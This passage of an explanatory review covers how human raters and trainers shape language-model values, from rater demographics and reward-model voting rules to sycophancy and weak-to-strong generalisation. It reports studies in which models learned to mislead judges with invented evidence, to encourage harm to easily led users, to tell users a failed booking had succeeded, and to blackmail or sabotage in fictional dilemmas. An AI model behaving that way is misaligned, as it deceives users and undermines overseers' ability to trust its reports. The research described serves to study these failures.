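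The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a model from Mistral rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American and British samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how much other people liked that model. Groups of 10 tended to pick models that other people liked less than those picked by groups of 100. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that the population as a whole liked less than those picked by representative groups of 100. When 100 white people chose, the population's average satisfaction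 went up, but non-white people were worse off.

Demographic traits are a poor guide to what one person thinks. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. Traits such as education, politics and empathy explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%. A company could therefore match its raters to the population by age, sex and politics and still end up with unrepresentative views. But even a small average difference between groups can decide a close vote.

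### The answers people get to choose from

Trainers who compare answers can teach a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that mentions their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model only offers secular answers, a rater who wants one that mentions her faith can't express that preference by comparing them.

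In a survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers written to express different values. Within every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers and whether they put security or self-expression first. But 21 leading language models, answering in English, nearly always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range of the models' answers.

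The researchers then tested whether a trainer with firm values could change a model, using an AI judge that always tried to pick the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained model expressed the value hardly more often than the original. When a single model was instructed to write four answers with diverse values, the trained model beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A trainer can therefore seem to teach badly when the available answers don't express the value the trainer wants.

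Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The typical person made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This makes it easier to tell lasting differences between people from one-off choices.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Suppose a company asks 100 people to rate an answer, and 48 call it harmful while 52 don't. The company then removes 20 raters who seem inconsistent, 5 who called the answer harmful and 15 who didn't. Although no rater has changed their mind, the majority now calls the answer harmful, 43 to 37.

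If the 20 inconsistent raters had answered at random, a split this lopsided towards "not harmful" would occur only about 2% of the time. The vote cannot establish whether careless people tend to miss harm or the filter misclassifies people with permissive views as careless, and so removes them because of their values.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied such a filter with the PluriHarms ratings. They report that it flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but their appendix suggests that the effect is smaller. They simulated votes by five raters at a time, drawn from all raters, only the more consistent half, or only the less consistent half. Compared with votes from all raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped with the more consistent half, and 11 flipped with the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to count both sets of flips,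 but a company would only remove the inconsistent raters, which flipped 17 verdicts, or 11%.

The 13-point gap is between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Removing a random half would probably flip some close verdicts too, but the researchers don't report how many. PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline requests, so filtering raters would probably flip fewer verdicts in ordinary data.

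A bigger problem is that the filter defines inconsistency as how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, divided by how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. One rater might score every request about self-harm near 90, whether it is a question about the academic literature or a request for instructions. Another might give the academic question 10 and the request for instructions 95. Both might repeat their scores a month later, but the filter would count the second rater as less consistent.

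The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic over people who judge each request separately. People who condemn whole topics will also tend to give higher harm ratings on average. This could explain part of the correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unstable judgements are more permissive. Showing people the same request twice would be a fairer test of consistency.

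### One reward for people who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, without information about who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when people want different things. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the other answers, a voting rule called the Borda count.

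For example, suppose 100 people compare three answers to a question about abortion. Fifty-five like a direct answer best, then a hedged one, then a refusal. The other 45 like the hedged answer best, then the refusal, then the direct answer. The table shows how often each answer wins:

| Answer | Against direct | Against hedged | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
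| Hedged | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The hedged answer gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the direct one to both alternatives. Without the refusal, the direct answer would have won by 55 to 45. Whoever picks the answers to compare can therefore change what the model learns, even with the same raters.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55 raters claimed to prefer the refusal to the hedged answer, the averages would be 55% for the direct answer, 50% for the refusal and 45% for the hedged answer, so their preferred answer, the direct one, would come first. Hired labellers have little reason to do this, but activists who rate a public chatbot might.

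The rule also takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users, most of whom are well off. Suppose that information about grants for low-income students is worth −1 point to each of the 80% of users who find it a small nuisance, and 10 points to each of the other 20%. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

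No learner can reliably fix this problem from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how much people care. Giving reliable trainers more weight doesn't help if everyone already reports their wishes accurately. It's also not obvious that strong feelings should count for more. The researchers point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Models trained on different groups' feedback

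In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn different behaviour from different groups. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to prompts about gender-related topics. They then trained seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants.

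Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.01).

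These results don't show that some groups teach better than others. Liberals and white participants had given the original answers lower ratings for emotional awareness, and women had rated them as more toxic, so these groups may have given the models more to correct. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. If it rates emotional awareness more as liberals do, models that learned from liberals will score higher. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so each model learned from a mixture of views.

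The way the researchers combined ratings made a bigger difference. The table shows how much training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | −22.9 |
| Majority vote | −15.8 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −14.6 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −3.9 |

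The last method did badly at least partly because people disagreed on about 85% of the answers, which left little data to train on. But the amount of data can't easily explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both reduce the ratings to one per answer. A more likely reason is that an average still reflects strong objections. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. The developers who choose between these methods may therefore influence the model more than the mix of men and women among its raters does.

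### Pretraining and example answers

Raters also have less influence if most of a model's values come from elsewhere. Before anyone rates its answers, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Reward models usually start as copies of a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

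Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built from Gemma to words about relationships. In earlier work, Christian had compared a Llama and a Gemma reward model that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences. The Llama version scored "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version "Love". The new study found a similar difference in the underlying language models before any preference training, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. The same trainers can therefore produce reward models with different values, although scores for one-word answers are weak evidence of how a chatbot would advise someone.

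Developers usually train a model on example answers before they train it on preferences. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on topics such as immigration through both stages, and found that the example answers shaped a model's values more than the preferences did. With one set of examples, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. With another set, the same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

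Preference training usually changed a model's values less. The researchers think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. But on climate change, one algorithm raised support by 27 points, while another raised it by only 1 point with the same data. Preference training could also reshape a model's values when Bhatia and colleagues made preference data with a clear contrast in values.

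Trainers may still matter despite these results. Training on example answers is a form of behavioural cloning, so whoever writes the examples is a demonstrator and may have more influence than the people who later compare outputs. In these experiments, though, the demonstrators were mostly other language models, such as GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers that made the models more neutral. The preferences behind the figures on climate change also came from an AI, so the study provides little evidence about how much human raters can change a model.

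### Instructions and written principles

The instructions a company gives raters may matter more than who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters picked the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They trained a reward model on each half and tested both with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. The two halves contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap, but it is far larger than any gap between groups in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

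A reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This lowered the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method gives more weight to objections, so using it is also a choice about whose wishes should count.

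Developers can also give the instructions to an AI grader, which is cheaper than paying people. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles. The people who write the list are trainers too, even if they never judge an answer themselves. People who write rubrics, or scoring guides for particular kinds of task, have the same kind of influence. A badly worded principle can affect every comparison the grader applies it to, whereas a rater's mistake affects only one.

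The people who write the principles don't control everything, however. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model uses one principle at a time, so the list doesn't settle which principle takes priority when two conflict. They also compared human preferences with those of three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the models ranked principles quite differently from people. Where the list gives no guidance, the grading model relies on its own priorities, which come partly from its pretraining and from whoever trained it.

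Ali and colleagues say that small groups of developers often define the norms that models learn. One exception is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which drew its principles from members of the public. Ghafouri and colleagues wrote in 2026 that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even as developers turn to synthetic feedback and to tasks whose answers a computer can check. They give no figures for individual companies, so it is hard to say how much companies differ in their reliance on human preferences.

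The same people might teach a model different values by writing principles for it than by rating its answers. Before they talked to any model, participants in PRISM said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They later said which of these qualities had made them choose one answer over another. Kirk and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, perhaps partly because the importance of a quality depends on the conversation.

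## Whether weak trainers produce misaligned agents

Trainers who want the right thing from an agent can still make mistakes that teach it the wrong thing. Whether the agent becomes clumsy or learns to pursue the wrong goal competently depends more on what the mistakes have in common than on how many there are.

Three trainers of the mug robot could each pick the worse clip a fifth of the time, but for different reasons:

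| Weakness | Example | What the robot tends to learn | Do more comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | Random slips | The right goal, but slowly | Yes |
| Systematic | Always picking the faster clip | To hurry | No |
| Exploitable | Assuming the mug is safe when the arm blocks the view | To block the view | No |

An exploitable weakness is a systematic error that the agent can cause by its own behaviour. OpenAI's robot hand caused one when it moved between the camera and the object.

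### Random errors

Suppose careful trainers prefer clip A to clip B 60% of the time. A weaker trainer judges as they do but presses the wrong button with probability e. She then picks A with probability

0.6(1 − e) + 0.4e = 0.5 + 0.1(1 − 2e)

As long as e is below one half, A still wins most comparisons. The slips shrink its lead over an even split to 1 − 2e times its original size. If e is 0.3, the lead falls from 10 percentage points to 4.

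A smaller lead is harder to tell from luck. The share of wins in n comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so a learner that wants the lead to be twice the standard error needs 1/lead² comparisons. That is 100 for a lead of 0.1 and 625 for a lead of 0.04. For close pairs in general, random slips multiply the data needed by about

1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Share of answers flipped | Data needed, compared with no flips |
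|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

An agent needs more answers from a trainer who flips 30% of them, but with enough answers it can still learn the right goal.

If the company doesn't collect the extra data, random errors can do more harm. With too few comparisons, a reward model overrates some answers by chance, and training steers the agent towards them. For example, if 100 answers are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. More comparisons of that answer would correct its score, but they wouldn't correct a systematic error.

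### How training magnifies a shared lean

Language models often tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when raters slightly favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so no random error remains.

In the simplest case, raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The training step makes each answer more or less likely according to

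new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the original model agreed with the false belief in 30% of its answers, the share changes as follows:

| β | Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Raters prefer the correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

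The agent can end up agreeing nearly always even if no rater feels strongly about agreement. The same training pressure almost removes this fault when raters lean slightly against agreement.

Raters can also prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward model that favours corrections overall. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the result depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement, taken over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. Suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so the reward model favours corrections because nearly every rater catches the error in the tenth pair, even though most miss the errors in the other nine.

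The researchers tested whether public reward models score answers higher when they agree with a user's false belief or when they correct it. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers received a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and picking from a larger number increased it further. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made agreement rarer.

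### Whether raters cause sycophancy

To test whether these reward models could have learned to favour agreement from their raters, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same preference in Anthropic's human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and fitted a formula to predict which answer the crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also preferred truthful answers.

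Sharma and colleagues then tested people directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up compared an answer that corrected the misconception with one that endorsed it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts.

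Another part of the study shows how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers per misconception and had a judge choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which chose a truthful answer whenever there was one, still chose a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time.

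Sycophancy fits the definition of misalignment better than that of incompetence. In one test, the assistants could all identify who wrote each of 15 famous poems, but they often went along with a user who attributed a poem to the wrong poet.

However, raters are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from before any training on example answers to the finished product. Even the earliest versions shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Nobody had yet rated their answers, so they must have learned this from ordinary text.

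The models began giving in to objections later in training. After each model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The early versions mostly kept their answers. The finished models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones.

In the Tülu-3 family of models, this behaviour was most common after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage. The people or models that write example answers may therefore contribute to it as much as the raters do. Yao and colleagues can't identify which part of the training data is responsible, and their main tests covered fairly small models that answered with a single letter.

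### Approval without correctness

An agent whose mistakes are hard to spot can earn approval by making them even harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches models to do this. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and for the programs, 10 students had ten minutes. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

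The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and once with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. The program model got its reward for passing two easy tests, a stand-in for the simple checks that people run. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training:

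| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the case where approval rose by 9.4. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained program model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests.

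Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task, made more errors after the training, so the effect did not depend on a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable judges, which they name as a limitation.

The models' training also had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models for the story task never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

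Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't improve, but perhaps not why it got slightly worse. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the other two models.

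The critics don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but their criticism changes what the original experiment is evidence of. The human judges had the stories, and they still accepted more wrong answers from a model whose reward had come from a judge without access to the stories. The result is some evidence about what happens when trainers can't check what they approve, but little evidence about trainers who have the information they need.

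*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace. After an assistant was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%, and it used four kinds of misleading language more often. On questions about politics, vague wording increased by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%.

### When a few users are enough

Even if only 2% of trainers approve of bad behaviour, an agent can learn to behave badly with them if it can tell who will judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. A small share of them, whose descriptions implied that they were easily led,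 approved when the chatbot encouraged such behaviour.

The chatbot learned to encourage these users and to give everyone else sensible advice, even when the first group made up only 2% of the total. Encouraging everyone would have gotten approval from 2 users in 100 and disapproval from the rest, whereas by adapting to each user the chatbot could get approval from nearly everyone. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention that these users were gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

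The sensible advice shows that the chatbot could still behave well, but it also makes the problem hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling.

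The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so these experiments don't show how many real people would do so. But they suggest that the average quality of trainers is a poor guide to an agent's safety if the agent can recognise the weak ones.

Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. But Williams and colleagues point out that raters reveal something about themselves when they write the messages they judge replies to, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that such raters produce more sycophantic models, because a person who holds a false belief will both express it and reward agreement with it. If they are right, a company could reduce sycophancy with the same raters by having them judge replies to other people's messages.

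### Agents that surpass their trainers

Weak trainers don't always produce weak agents. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in online chess games. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when they always played the move they assigned the highest probability.

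Always playing the most probable move works like a vote. Suppose that in a position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% split evenly between three different blunders. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always chooses the most common move plays it every time, which may be better than any of the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that copying the proportions cannot beat the best player in the data, assuming for simplicity that every player contributes equally in every position.

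But if the 60% all make the same tempting blunder, the model that follows the majority will make it every time. This may help explain why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. The researchers link its failure to a lack of variety in the data.

The same difference between individual and shared errors appears when trainers give scores. Suppose each trainer's score is wrong by a shared amount s plus an individual error with standard deviation v. If n trainers score the same answer, the expected squared error of their average is

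s² + v²/n

If s is 1 point and v is 3, one trainer has an expected squared error of 10. Nine trainers bring it down to 2 and 900 bring it down to 1.01, but no number of trainers brings it below 1. Weighting the trainers by how well they agree doesn't remove the shared part either, and can make it worse.

Raters can make the same error for reasons unrelated to ability. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for bias caused by changes in the raters' state. Such changes could affect many judgements in the same way.

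An agent can also surpass its trainers because it already knows more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had weak language models label data and trained much stronger ones on the labels. They measured how much of the strong model's advantage survived:

share of gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

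When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a far weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between its teacher's accuracy and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model 90%, a student that recovers half the gap is right 75% of the time. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when its training also encouraged it to rely on its own confident predictions.

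The teachers' errors here were systematic, since a weak model tends to fail on particular kinds of question. The student could still overcome many of them because it only needed to learn which task was wanted, not how to do it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, adds that the teacher has to generalise well and that the student's training has to stop before it starts to copy the teacher's errors.

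These results are less reassuring about values than about ability. The student models in Burns and colleagues' study did worst at predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the task closest to learning what people want. The teachers were also models, and their errors may be easier to overcome than people's, because a strong model has been trained on a great deal of human writing and may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's. The researchers suggest using people with a child's level of knowledge as weak teachers in future work.

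### Whether narrow bad teaching spreads

A weak trainer usually makes mistakes about particular things, such as the safety of a program or the side effects of a drug. Those mistakes would matter much more if they changed how the agent behaves in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can happen. After they trained language models to write code with security flaws, the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

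*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that the effect is broad but uneven, so a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others. The researchers could partly predict which questions would be affected by examining the model's internal activity before the narrow training began. The same bad lesson may therefore spread differently in different models.

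The data in these experiments was very different from what an ordinary weak trainer produces. It was consistently bad in one way, whereas a careless person's mistakes appear among many correct answers, usually in a dataset that other people also contributed to. The experiments are better evidence about datasets with one dominant fault, which could come from a group of trainers who all make the same mistake or from one person who supplies all the data for a narrow subject.

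The effects of good teaching can also spread, if the teaching includes the reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

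Training on examples of an assistant advising people about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best result from the first kind of data with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice made a large difference. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% when a model had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and 19% without that revision.

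This suggests that two human demonstrators who would both do the right thing can still teach very different lessons, depending on whether they explain themselves. Similarly, the robot demonstrations all succeeded, but some produced good policies and others produced bad ones. But Kutasov and colleagues used examples written by models, so they have not shown that people differ in this way.

They also concluded that Claude resorted to blackmail because its earlier training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including stories about AI. The earlier training hadn't taught it to blackmail. An agent can therefore be misaligned because its trainers never covered a situation, even if they made no mistakes in the ones they did cover.

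### How much one trainer can matter

Most of this evidence concerns whole datasets, to which any one person contributes little. About 20 crowdworkers once supplied around 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, an average of 4% each. If one of them always preferred answers that agree with the user and the other raters were evenly split, raters would prefer the agreeing answer in 52% of comparisons (0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04). In the earlier example with β at 10, this person would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 49%.

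If the others prefer corrections 55% of the time, agreement wins only 0.96 × 0.45 + 0.04 = 47.2% of the time, and the agent still learns to correct people. One biased trainer can therefore decide which behavior the agent learns only when the rest are almost evenly divided or when nobody else covers the subject, as when one person trains a household robot alone.

### A direct test

None of the studies described here gave similar agents to strong and weak human trainers and then measured the agents' values. In robotics, researchers compared trainers of different ability but measured the robots' success rather than their values. Ali and colleagues trained separate language models on different groups' ratings, but the groups differed in sex, politics and race, not in skill.

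A direct test could begin by asking 60 people to compare pairs of answers to questions with a known correct answer. Some pairs would appear twice, to show how random each person's mistakes are. Other pairs would contain two accurate answers that express different values. Researchers could then compare strong and weak trainers who want the same things.

Every participant would then compare the same 1,000 pairs of answers, including many in which the wrong answer is flattering or sounds confident. At a minute per pair, this would take about 1,000 hours across all participants, compared with 150 hours of human work in the study by Wen and colleagues. The researchers would train a separate reward model and agent on each person's choices, starting from the same language model each time, and repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

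Each agent would also need a comparison agent trained on the correct choices, with some flipped at random to match its trainer's error rate. If a weak trainer's agent behaved like its comparison agent, her mistakes would only have reduced the amount of useful training data. If it was more sycophantic or deceptive, the cause would be the pattern of her mistakes, since both agents were trained with the same error rate.

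The tests would have to separate ability from conduct. The researchers could ask each agent factual questions without hinting at the user's opinion, then repeat them with a user who expresses a false belief. An agent that fails both times merely lacks ability, but one that answers correctly at first and then agrees with the false belief has learned to please people rather than tell the truth. Dilemmas like those of Kutasov and colleagues would show whether the agent also behaves badly in other situations.

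Finally, the researchers could repeat the training with half the comparisons and with several levels of β. Harm from random errors should shrink as the data grows, while harm from systematic errors should remain and get worse as training pushes harder towards high rewards. The researchers could also look for exploitable weaknesses by having the trainers judge new answers from their own agents and checking whether the trainers' error rates rise.
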